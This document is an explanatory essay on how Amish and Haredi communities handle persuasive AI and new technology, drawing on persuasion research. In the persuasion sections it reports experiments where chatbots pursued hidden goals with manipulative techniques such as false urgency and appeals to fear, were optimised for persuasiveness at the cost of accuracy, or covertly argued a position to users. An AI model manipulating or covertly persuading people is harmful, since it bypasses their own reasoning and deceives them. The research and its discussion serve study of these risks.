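# How communities resist persuasive AI while still adopting useful tools

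## How persuasive AI is, and what resisting it means

Conversational AI is software that answers questions and holds discussions in ordinary language. The best-known examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, programs that learn to produce writing from very large collections of text. Hundreds of millions of people talk to a chatbot every week about homework, contracts, symptoms and recipes, and some ask about politics or religion. When a chatbot explains a tax proposal, it can also make a person more or less supportive of it, and the person may appreciate the explanation without noticing that their opinion has changed.

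Resisting persuasion by AI is a private matter for an individual but a collective one for a community. A community here means any group whose members share beliefs and rules, such as a church, a school or the volunteers who run an online encyclopedia. Few such groups want to do without a tool as useful as a chatbot. Yet if most members consult one, whoever trains or instructs it gains some influence over what the group believes, and nobody in the group has agreed to that. Religious communities faced a version of this problem with the telephone, television and the internet, and psychologists have long studied how individuals withstand persuasion. This experience and research are relevant to chatbots, though much of both predates them.

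Researchers usually measure an AI's persuasiveness by having people rate their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talk with an AI that argues for the statement, and then rate it again. A control group has no conversation or chats about something neutral. The persuasive effect is the average difference between the two groups, in percentage points. An effect of 10 points means that the average answer moved 10 points along the scale, not that one person in ten changed sides.

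### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between the two. But those studies used models that are now old, and four of the seven tested a single written message rather than a conversation.

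AI is more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is probably the largest study of the subject. In it, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a set position. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for the larger GPT-4.5 the gain was 52%.

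The study mainly tested which features of an AI make it persuasive. Size helped only moderately. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training would add about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from raw text, could make a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also tried post-training aimed specifically at persuasion. They trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift a listener, had the chatbot draft at least twelve replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial one. A group worried about persuasive AI therefore has reason to worry about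 more than a few large companies.

The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Models told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 points for those told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some techniques that campaigners prize, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. Personalisation, which means tailoring arguments to what the AI knows about the listener, added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point under any method. The more persuasive versions made more checkable factual claims per conversation. By the study's estimate, the number of such claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions.

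The researchers used an AI fact-checker to assess 466,769 of the claims, and it rated 81% of them more accurate than not. They had compared its ratings with those of professionals. Accuracy fell under the methods that raised persuasion. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, against 78% with other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods that Hackenburg and colleagues identified moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people initially opposed, but nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate. Falsehood does not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product, perhaps because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones.

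### Against skilled humans

A second set of experiments, first released in June 2026, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations on doorsteps or in the street, and 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

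| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points no matter who they competed with. In the main analysis, none of the 275 laypeople and debaters matched the AI's average. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours with a tool. It showed them how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have said in their place. The debaters improved by one point, which could be chance. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length.

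Again the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. More troublingly, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the listener felt that the other party had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were also as likely as accurate ones to go with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot.

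People's attitude to machines may also make AI more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which every participant debated an AI, on questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, but some believed they were debating a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think of an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it, and when they don't argue, they also stop defending their own view. If that holds more widely, labelling an AI as an AI could lower people's resistance to it.

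The last of the June 2026 experiments measured people's behaviour instead of their opinions on a scale. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, increased them by 21.3 pence.

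An AI that is better at changing minds is not necessarily better at getting people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to another website and entered a name and email address. Conversation with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and by 19.7 in the next. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and across conditions the two effects had no detectable correlation. Telling the AI to supply facts was among the best instructions for changing opinions but the worst of eight for collecting signatures, though it still increased signing. Opinions shifted mainly among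 people who had not supported the cause, while the increase in signing came mainly from existing supporters.

That last finding matters for any group that wants to monitor its members' exposure. A congregation or union might survey its members every year, find their opinions unchanged, and still miss that an outside party had mobilised the minority who already agreed with it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

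In these studies, persuasion means any influence on belief or behaviour, including honest influence. Manipulation is the narrower category of influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from rational persuasion by whether the influence works through the listener's own reasoning. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for example by playing on guilt or misrepresenting the facts. On this account, manipulation always causes a process harm, because it fails to respect a person's capacity to decide. It may also cause an outcome harm, by leading the person to a choice against their own interest.

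The distinction is easier to draw than to use as a defence. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and food supplements. One version of the model had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative techniques such as false urgency and appeals to fear. Another had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% of the second's, yet the two versions changed beliefs about equally often. The results for investments and supplements were more mixed, and overall the frequency of manipulation did not consistently predict its success.

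So a community that teaches its members to recognise guilt-tripping and false urgency protects them from a real wrong, but it may leave much of the measured persuasive effect intact. The most effective technique in the political experiments, the rapid supply of claims, is hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Each claim in a chatbot's argument meets that description. But the AI in the June 2026 experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which is too short for anyone to inspect them all.

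### How far the results reach

Researchers measured these effects by paying people to discuss an assigned topic, mostly in one sitting, by text, with a stranger or a machine. The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The earlier conversation had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

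The experiments' main limitation is that they study individuals. None gave a chatbot to a whole parish or school and tracked its shared beliefs, so they cannot show whether members whose views have each shifted a little would persuade one another to shift further or to return to their original views. Results from British survey participants also may not hold elsewhere. In the DeepMind experiments, outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

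A field experiment from November 2026 gives a stronger reason for doubt. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, they switched some participants to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a tiny shift compared with how widely people's answers varied. Other participants had a single open argument with a chatbot at the end of the study, which moved their opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have shifted an estimated 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

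This is partly because the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of the targeted users never encountered it. But even those who did changed their views very little, presumably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the altered chatbot as more biased, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

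This fits what several sceptics had argued. Simon holds that being persuasive is easy compared with getting people's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts the laboratory results but finds no evidence of comparable effects in the world, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026) doubt the broader idea, much older than chatbots, that slight stimuli easily sway voters. Together, these arguments make lasting and harmful manipulation of a whole population look considerably harder than a 13-point effect would suggest.

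These findings are less reassuring for a particular community. The hidden campaign failed largely because people seldom talk to a chatbot about basic income. Members of a religious group may well ask one about the points of doctrine that trouble them, and a teacher may ask one how to teach. In those cases the user raises the subject, so the exchange is more like the open conversation than the passing remark. The experiment also covered only one issue over eight weeks and used a deliberately restrained instruction, and Velez and colleagues expect more opportunities for persuasion as people use chatbots in more parts of their lives. The plausible danger for a community is therefore gradual influence, with many members taking their real questions to the same outside adviser often enough that the effect has no time to fade.

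### Whose independence

Resisting such influence can mean preserving a community's independent judgement or an individual's. Community independence means that a group's shared beliefs and rules change through its own deliberation, not through an outside persuader. Individual independence means that a person can weigh evidence and reach a view that differs from the group's.

A group can control how its beliefs change without leaving its members able to question them. Suppose a congregation meets for three evenings and votes that no member will consult a chatbot, or any outside book, about doctrine, and that anyone who voices doubts afterwards will lose their place in the congregation's school. Its doctrine will then change only when the congregation changes it, but a member who suspects the doctrine is mistaken has nothing to check the suspicion against and no safe way to act on it. The reverse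 also happens. The members of a reading club might each ask the same assistant about every book, weigh its answers honestly, and find after a year that they all share its taste, without ever having discussed the change.

People will disagree about how much the congregation has lost. Its rule has succeeded if the aim is to continue a way of life. But if a group's judgement deserves protection because it belongs to the members, it matters whether they could have judged otherwise. Outside persuaders are also sometimes right, so a group whose members cannot take in an unwelcome argument will keep its mistaken beliefs along with the rest. Conversations with AI have, for example, reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

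A community that refuses AI altogether resists its persuasion, because a chatbot cannot persuade people who never talk to it. But the community also gives up translations, medical explanations and help with accounts, most of which carry little risk to anyone's convictions. If members still want the tool, success has to involve selective adoption, which means accepting it for some uses, places or people and refusing it for others. For example, a school might allow a chatbot for checking code but not for marking essays.

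An individual member's counterpart to selective adoption is discernment, the ability to tell manipulative or false messages from honest ones. General distrust is a poor substitute, though it can look like discernment in a careless test, because a person who disbelieves everything will reject every false claim. In the 2025 experiments, about four-fifths of the AI's claims were accurate, so a listener who dismissed them all would have rejected roughly four accurate claims for each inaccurate one. The 2026 participants appeared to lack discernment during conversations, which gives a community some reason to settle its rules before its members talk to an AI.

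## How Amish churches decide which technologies to adopt

The Amish are the usual example of people who settle such rules together. They are a Christian group that grew out of the Anabaptist movement of sixteenth-century Europe, which baptized only people old enough to ask for it. They still travel by horse and buggy. Steven Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015) counts more than 300,000 Amish across 31 American states and eastern Canada. No national body governs them. Each local congregation, or church district, has about sixteen to twenty households and makes its own rules on technology. The United States has about 2,600 of these churches, according to Erik German's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026) in *New York Magazine*.

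Someone usually starts using a new device before an Amish church has decided whether to allow it, and the church makes up its mind while watching. This differs from the popular account, in which the church first judges whether the device would be good for the community and only then lets people have it.

### The Ordnung

A district's rules are called its Ordnung, the German word for order. They cover dress and leisure as well as technology, and few districts write them down. Among the Old Order Amish, the traditional branch most outsiders picture, the Ordnung forbids members to own cars, televisions, radios or personal computers, or to draw electricity from public lines, as Elizabethtown College's *Regulations* explains. People promise to obey it when they are baptised, usually between the ages of 17 and 21, knowing that breaking the promise can lead to church discipline and perhaps excommunication.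 Unbaptised teenagers have not made this promise, so in some communities they own things their parents are forbidden to own.

Twice a year, before the spring and autumn communion services, the members of each district review and affirm the Ordnung. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote, and Nolt mentions anecdotal evidence that women's opinions have sometimes been decisive. The district's leaders, all men, are typically a bishop, two ministers and a deacon. The bishop cannot decide for the church, but he manages the agenda of its meetings, so he can delay a change by postponing the vote or allow one by not raising it at a meeting.

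### From one man's gadget to a rule

Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired* who has visited several Amish communities, describes how the process starts in *Amish Hackers*, an essay on his website The Technium. A man he calls Ivan, who is always the first to try new gadgets, thinks of a way to justify one in Amish terms and asks his bishop if he may try it. The bishop agrees, provided Ivan will give it up if the church decides that it isn't helping him or is hurting others. Ivan's family, neighbours and bishop then watch what happens. If all seems well, other people copy him, though the bishops can still say no years later.

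According to a story Kelly heard, cell phones came into use after two ministers who were also building contractors asked to use them. The bishops were reluctant, and suggested that the phones stay in the vans of the men's hired drivers. Some farmers who had credit cards overspent and fell into debt, and their families had to help them recover. After a trial period, the elders ruled against the cards.

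Many changes involve fewer requests and fewer rulings. *2013 Amish Conference*, published by the website Amish America, includes a talk by an Old Order man from Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, on how the Ordnung changes. By his account, change begins when individuals respond to a practical need. Ministers discuss the Ordnung at their own meetings twice a year and mostly try to resist or slow change. But changes "seldom receive explicit or formal sanction" and are accepted gradually, often by default.

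Nolt explains how this can happen even though change must always be justified. The meeting before communion is mainly about reaffirming old customs, so members have considerable freedom to try practices that no custom covers. A district may renew its ban on telephones in the home without saying how far from the home a telephone must be. One family then puts a telephone at the end of the lane, and another puts one in the workshop beside the house. The church may come to accept this, or it may tell people to pull back after months or years. An Amish delicatessen owner in WKNO's radio report *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful* followed a rule of thumb for such periods, which was to be neither the first in the neighbourhood to adopt a new technology nor the last. He wanted accounting software but still did his books with paper and pencil.

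Disagreements over technology can lead to a leader losing his position or a church splitting. *Amish Workarounds* (Ems, 2014), drawing on earlier research, describes a dispute in a northern Indiana settlement in the 1980s, when most members favoured kerosene refrigerators but some church leaders opposed them. Many of the churches adopted the refrigerators, one conservative bishop was out of office by the end, and a small group left for southern Michigan to form a stricter church. In 1964, bishops withheld communion from four whole districts in Lancaster County over machinery that the county's ministers had forbidden, according to an encyclopedia article on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. Within two years, thirty families under threat of excommunication were holding their own services, and about a hundred eventually joined the breakaway churches.

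Some of these quarrels are about who should decide. A congregation in Grantsville, Maryland, split in 1895 partly over the newly invented telephone and partly over how such decisions should be made and who should make them. According to an essay from Baylor University (2024) by a man who grew up on the more permissive side, members of his conference now buy cell phones without consulting their congregation, while Old Order members still consult theirs.

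During a trial, the church looks mainly at how a device affects the life around it. Amish people care little about what a new technology is or how it works, and a great deal about what adopting it would mean for the community, Ems writes in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*. Nolt quotes an Amish publication that calls the use of a car "hardly wrong in itself". The worry is that when everyone can use one freely, the members of a family drive off in different directions. Electricity from the grid raises a similar worry, because a house with a socket in every room can run any appliance, so the decision to accept the next one is practically made already.

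Some very modern technologies pass this test. Kelly met Amish farmers who grew maize genetically modified to resist an insect that topples the stalks. With fewer fallen stalks to pick up by hand, the farmers could keep their old harvesting equipment, stay out of debt and keep the family farm together. Whether a device passes can also depend on where it is used. Limits are strictest in Amish schools, less strict in homes and loosest on building sites far from home. Many churches let people use what they may not own, so a man may hire a car and driver but not buy a car. The rule is meant to make him depend on other people.

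### The telephone

Amish families in Lancaster County installed telephones at home in the early 1900s. Gossip over the lines led to conflicts, and in 1910 the families collectively disconnected their service. According to Nolt, the church had decided that a telephone takes speech out of its setting by removing the face, dress, gestures and silences that people take in when they meet. But telephones were clearly useful at times, so groups of families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes or along fences. The walk discouraged idle chat while still allowing essential calls.

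Businesspeople gradually moved their telephones closer to their shops. Ems summarises a history by Diane Zimmerman Umble, who found that the Lancaster Amish first saw the telephone as a threat but came to see it as necessary for dealing with customers, doctors and distant relatives. This change did not require overturning the 1910 decision, and the ban on telephones in the house remained. Many businesses still accept limits that their competitors would not. Some advertise 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning as the best time to call, when the owner is standing by an outdoor phone.

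Amish contractors took up cell phones in the early 1990s for building sites that had no telephone line yet. One Amish man told Nolt that since landlines were acceptable in certain circumstances, cell phones became "okay 2.0". The phones then gained text messages, cameras and, especially after 2007, fast access to the internet, which most churches had long treated as taboo. Members had accepted a telephone, and a few years later the same device could also show television, play games and give access to pornography.

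Some districts gave up cell phones after adopting them. Nolt visited places in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania where members had replaced theirs with a box that connects an ordinary cordless telephone to a wireless network, without texting or video. Kelly wrote that the Amish had not decided about cell phones in 1999 and were still trying them out ten years later. Other groups never adopted them. In 2015, members of the Swartzentruber Amish in upstate New York, an especially conservative group, would not speak into any telephone and asked their neighbours to make calls for them.

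### Control without a written rule

Ems began studying the Amish in 2012, as a doctoral student at Indiana University. She spent three years in their communities and interviewed about 30 of their leading figures. She repeatedly spoke with people who owned a cell phone even though their church had a rule against it. She concluded that much of the control over technology comes from three informal mechanisms.

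The one Ems describes most fully is teaching the proper use of a technology, which is mainly the job of bishops, ministers and deacons. They find out how members feel about a device and start public or private conversations that can turn opinion in a close-knit group for or against it. A businessman called Sam told Ems that young people must learn "the why" of what the Amish do not do. Ems thinks leaders often have more influence through such conversations than through official procedure.

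Communities also model new arrangements on old ones. With a cell phone in the driver's van, for example, the van serves as a mobile telephone booth. Another example is the black-box phone, a deliberately bulky telephone that a work crew shares. Ministers in one Indiana settlement hoped it would make individual cell phones unnecessary.

The remaining mechanism is identity. Using a technology in the proper way shows that a person is Amish. Ems met a furniture maker who received his customers' emails by fax through a service popular among the Amish. Its slowness was part of its purpose. The refrigerator dispute suggests that this mechanism stops working when a technology is mostly out of sight. According to the research that Ems summarises, the churches could accept kerosene refrigerators partly because they didn't affect the visible marks of Amish life, such as buggies and plain clothes. Only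 people who came into the kitchen would see the refrigerator.

Amish churches leave a lot to the individual. Noah, one of Ems's closest contacts, was a 57-year-old businessman and minister who had a smartphone and a Facebook account. He guided his use by what he called conviction, confession and contrition, meaning that he tried to set a good example, asked others to hold him to account and admitted his mistakes.

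Ems's evidence comes mainly from business owners and church leaders in Indiana. Business owners have the most to gain from technology, and by 2015 cell phones had been fairly common around Shipshewana, in northern Indiana, for at least a decade. She might have found something different in a stricter settlement. Her fieldwork also cannot show whether the informal controls will last. In a review of *Virtually Amish*, the book based on her research, Nolt (2023) suggested following the same communities over time to find out.

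### Chatbots in Holmes County

Holmes County, Ohio, has the highest concentration of Amish of any American county. Daniel Wengerd, a minister in an Old Order church there, took part in his congregation's decisions to forbid smartphones and social media and to allow e-bikes, flip phones, solar electricity and internet access with a religious filter. When Erik German visited in 2026, Wengerd's family was teasing him about a Valentine's note he had given his wife, Mary Ellen. She had found it so eloquent that she asked whether ChatGPT had written it. Wengerd admitted that it had, though he had made a couple of changes.

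Lewis Wengerd, 21, works for a concrete contractor and had to research an excavating machine the firm wanted to buy. He had no computer at hand and his church bans smartphones, so he used his flip phone to call 1-800-CHATGPT, which connects callers to the chatbot's voice version. Amish America retells the story in *1-800-CHATGPT*.

Most of the other uses are for business, such as emails, contracts and spreadsheets. Ian Wengerd, whose metal-fabrication company has about 30 staff, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. None of the people German interviewed used a smartphone. Maggie Harrison Dupré notes in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that they went online almost entirely at work, through Christian filtering services. John Wengerd, a 19-year-old who sells chickens and manages property, saw an advantage in not being able to lie in bed asking a chatbot questions.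 When he is vulnerable, he said, "it's not at my fingertips".

These are early adopters, and several of them are cousins. Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. That is fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000. The estimate is one expert's judgement, and Amish America is unsure whether it accounts for young people, some of whom can get a smartphone more easily than their parents can.

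So far AI is following the path that cell phones took. People with a business need, including a minister, were the first to use it, under arrangements their churches had already made for something else. Lewis Wengerd's call shows a weakness in those arrangements. The rules that German lists for Daniel's church cover devices and connections. A ban on smartphones keeps out most of what a smartphone does, but people can also reach a chatbot over an ordinary telephone line, and the Amish decided how to treat telephones decades ago.

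### How careful the evaluation is

Admirers outside the Amish treat the process as a model for dealing with AI. In Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman describes it as thoughtful evaluation by church elders, followed by experiments and compromises, and asks whether academics could have a similar conversation about language models. The term Amistics, which comes from Neal Stephenson's 2015 novel *Seveneves*, refers to the choices a culture makes about which technologies to accept. The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* argues that every culture makes such choices but the Amish are unusual in knowing they do, while people elsewhere let technologies develop without guiding them and work out the ethics afterwards. Cramer (2021) describes the Amish approach as a gamble that acting intentionally is worth more than the benefits of the technologies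 they turn down.

The Lancaster speaker's description of changes that slide in by default is hard to reconcile with this. So is the arrangement that David Weaver-Zercher, a historian of American religion, calls the Unspoken Deal in *Tech-savvy Amish*, his Anabaptist World review of Ems's book. Ministers preach against cell phones and the internet but do little to stop members from using them unless someone forces the issue. In return, business owners keep their computers simple or out of sight, or have non-Amish employees operate them. The Ordnung in such a district records what members are willing to say in public, which may be some years behind what they do.

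Decisions may also be less consensual than they look. In *Managing Ideologies* (1990), Kidder and Hostetler studied how the Amish of Lancaster County handle conflict. Hostetler had grown up in an Amish family, and the two interviewed Amish people, their neighbours and local officials. They concluded that leaders deliberately cultivate the belief that harmony and consensus prevail, while using strategies that do not fit that ideal. The study covered disputes and the law, not technology, but a bishop who can keep a question about technology off the agenda has a similar opportunity to make the church look united to outsiders.

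Still, the critics can't explain everything as drift. Lancaster households disconnected their telephones, elders withdrew credit cards, and members of some districts gave up cell phones they had come to rely on. The Amish seem to adopt technology less carefully than their admirers believe, but they seem better than almost any other group at giving it up. Kelly, who admires their method, thinks most people are good at trying things but bad at giving them up together, and he had seen no sign of other groups learning to do it.

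That ability depends on having time. Kelly's impression is that the Amish adopt technologies about fifty years after everyone else, when the drawbacks are clear and the product has stopped changing. The telephone changed little between 1910 and 1920. But a company can replace the AI model behind a telephone number overnight, and callers, who hear only a voice, may not notice. The British experiments of 2025 showed that post-training alone can make the same model more persuasive. A church could watch a chatbot for three years and approve it after the model it watched had been replaced. Meanwhile, if businesses like Ian Wengerd's come to depend on AI, the church will find it very hard to refuse.

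The historian Dixie Dillon Lane proposes a way around this in *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country*, a 2026 essay in Front Porch Republic. She argues that new forms of AI appear too quickly for anyone to judge them one at a time, so a community should first decide about whole categories, such as AI in schooling, and then allow exceptions. The Amish did this with cars. They decided against owning them and could then take their time over when to ride in one. The suggestion is sensible, but the flip-phone call shows that the choice of category matters. A church that wanted to limit chatbots would need a rule about asking a machine for advice, whatever device a member used.

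The news from Holmes County also revived an old accusation of inconsistency. *Amish Integrity?* (2026), a post on the blog Ethics Alarms, called it incoherent to embrace AI while rejecting cars, television and grid electricity, and compared Amish rules to a game whose players make them up as they go along. Part of this is easy to answer, because the Amish do not hold that modern devices are evil. They can consistently judge a chatbot in the office to be less of a threat to family life than a car in the drive, though they may be wrong about those effects. Nolt similarly defends letting members hire cars but not own them, which he thinks reflects a consistent wish to limit each person's self-reliance.

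Members who break their own church's rule are harder to defend. Ems argues that they have some freedom to choose tools that suit their work and values, and that they are not exploiting loopholes. In her view, they make these choices through sustained conversation with their families and churches, even though the results never enter the Ordnung. Her account fairly describes a changing rule when those conversations take place, as they seem to have with Noah, but it doesn't cover members who tell nobody. Ems regards discreet use as a sign of respect for shared values. Weaver-Zercher says this is a little like a son respecting his father's values by breaking the rules only when his father isn't looking.

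### Whether watching can detect a change of belief

The harms that the Amish have caught by trying out technologies were quarrels, debts and absences. Neighbours could see them, trace them to the telephone, the credit card or the car, and agree that they were bad. A car is also hard to hide, so neighbours would soon notice if someone bought one against the rules. Smartphones made this kind of supervision much harder. An Amish businessman who had given up his own cell phone told a group of young people in 2014 that individuals cannot reliably make good choices alone. As Nolt explains his argument, a phone with internet access undermines the group's judgement by hiding each person's choices from the group. Charles Jantzi, a psychologist whom Weaver-Zercher cites, feared in 2017 that social media might be a fatal mistake for the Amish.

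Even an honest chatbot user may have nothing to report. Participants in the 2026 experiments mostly failed to notice when the AI's claims were inaccurate, and an opinion that has moved a few points still feels like one's own. Over several years, a farmer might ask a chatbot now and then whether his church is too strict with teenagers, and come to think that it is. He would still drive a buggy and attend every service. If he eventually shared his view at a members' meeting, his neighbours would assume it was his own, and they might find it persuasive.

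The people who watch for changes may be changing as well. Ministers were among the first to ask for cell phones, Noah was a minister, and so is Daniel Wengerd. A church can compare a member who has a new device with members who don't, but only while enough members are still without one. Once most members consult the same chatbot, a slow shift in what they all believe would look like ordinary agreement. They could then follow the proper procedure and vote to change the Ordnung based on opinions that came partly from outside.

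The Amish have failed to stop gradual change before. Until the 1970s, most of them could make a good living by farming. Then the price of farms doubled and tripled in less than fifteen years, and many families turned to construction or opened small businesses. The Lancaster speaker described this as a practical response by individuals, with the church regulating the pace. The new work brought customers, deadlines and competitors, which now make telephones and chatbots seem necessary. One Amish man quoted by Peaceful Societies, in a summary of research from 2007, worried that each piece of modern equipment left his people more "drawn into the swirl of the world". It was harder to bring that gradual effect before a members' meeting than a piece of equipment.

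The Amish can sometimes notice when a member's mind has changed. They know one another very well, and Mary Ellen Wengerd needed only a few sentences to tell that her husband had not written his own love letter. But she recognised a change of style, and a change in his beliefs, put into his own words, would have been much harder to spot. In the review before communion, the church asks every member directly whether they still agree with the rules, which is more than most organisations do. But some members with doubts will say yes and keep the doubts to themselves, because they know that the church can discipline people who break their baptismal promise and that excommunication can lead to devastating shunning.

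For now, low exposure to chatbots probably protects the Amish of Holmes County more than watching one another does. Few of them use chatbots, and those who do mostly ask about contracts and machinery. In the eight-week American experiment, hidden persuasion achieved little, in part because its subject seldom came up, and church discipline is unlikely to come up in a conversation about excavators. This protection lasts only as long as members keep personal questions away from the chatbot, and the Valentine's note already went beyond business. To learn how far such use had gone, a church would have to ask its members what they discuss with the chatbot, because neighbours cannot see those conversations.

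## Bans, filters and approved phones in Haredi communities

Haredi communities try to prevent such conversations. The Haredim are strictly Orthodox Jews, most of whom live in Israel or in and around New York. Some belong to Hasidic groups such as Gur, Satmar and Skver, each led by a rabbi called a rebbe. Others, known as Lithuanian, follow the heads of their yeshivas, the academies where men study religious texts, often well into adulthood.

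Members of an Amish district vote on its rules, whereas among the Haredim, rabbis make the ruling. A committee or filtering company then carries out the ruling by blocking phone numbers and altering phones, and schools and families pressure anyone who ignores it. This control is centralized only within each group. Byron points out in *The Jewish Case Against AI* (2026) that traditional Orthodoxy has no governing body, so a ban that binds one group may not bind another.

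### How a ruling becomes a phone

Israel has the most complete system. Religion News Service's *Israel's new policy on 'kosher cellphones' is an abomination for Haredi rabbis* describes it as it stood in the summer of 2022. Rabbis had at first banned the internet outright, then allowed filtered internet on home computers as people came to need it for work, but they would not accept smartphones. The Rabbinical Committee for Communications worked with Israel's three main mobile operators to create the kosher phone, which has no internet, messaging, video or radio. The committee also decides which numbers a kosher phone cannot call. It blocked phone-sex services, but also welfare agencies, support centres for victims of domestic and sexual violence, and organisations that help people leave the community.

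Kosher phones have their own range of numbers, so anyone who receives a call can tell whether the caller is using one. This makes their use easy to enforce. Parents without an approved number cannot enrol their children in Haredi schools. A man with an unapproved phone doesn't count towards the ten needed for public prayer, and other families avoid arranging marriages with the children of smartphone users. Haredi newspapers may not carry advertisements that send customers to ordinary numbers. Some enforcement is violent. In 2022, vigilantes wrecked shops that sold smartphones near Jerusalem's largest Haredi neighbourhood and assaulted customers.

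The Amish businessman who gave up his cell phone worried that such devices hide each person's choices from the group, but a kosher number shows others what kind of phone a person has. Ashuri, Shacham and Vidmann (2025), in *Do mobile phone numbers have politics?*, describe how Haredi leaders use numbers to identify members with unauthorised phones. They analysed 1,905 posts that members of an ultra-Orthodox forum wrote after the government announced a reform that would have let people keep their number when they changed provider, and so conceal what kind of phone they had. Forum members saw the numbers as instruments of economic, political and cultural power.

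The rabbis won that dispute. Israel's High Court suspended the reform in 2022, and in July 2024 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed a law requiring anyone who switches from a kosher phone to an ordinary one to give up their number. The Jerusalem Post's *Series of controversial laws pass in legislative blitz ahead of summer recess* (2024) puts the number of people in the system at about 600,000. Haredi politicians argued that many citizens wanted the arrangement and had a right to choose it. Opponents replied that it let the committee pressure people who would choose otherwise. JPPI's *High Court Snuffs Out Hope for Tech-Savvy Haredim*, a hostile opinion piece from a Jerusalem think tank, says that 84% of adult Haredim in Israel use kosher phones and that joining is voluntary only in the sense that nobody forces people to be ultra-Orthodox.

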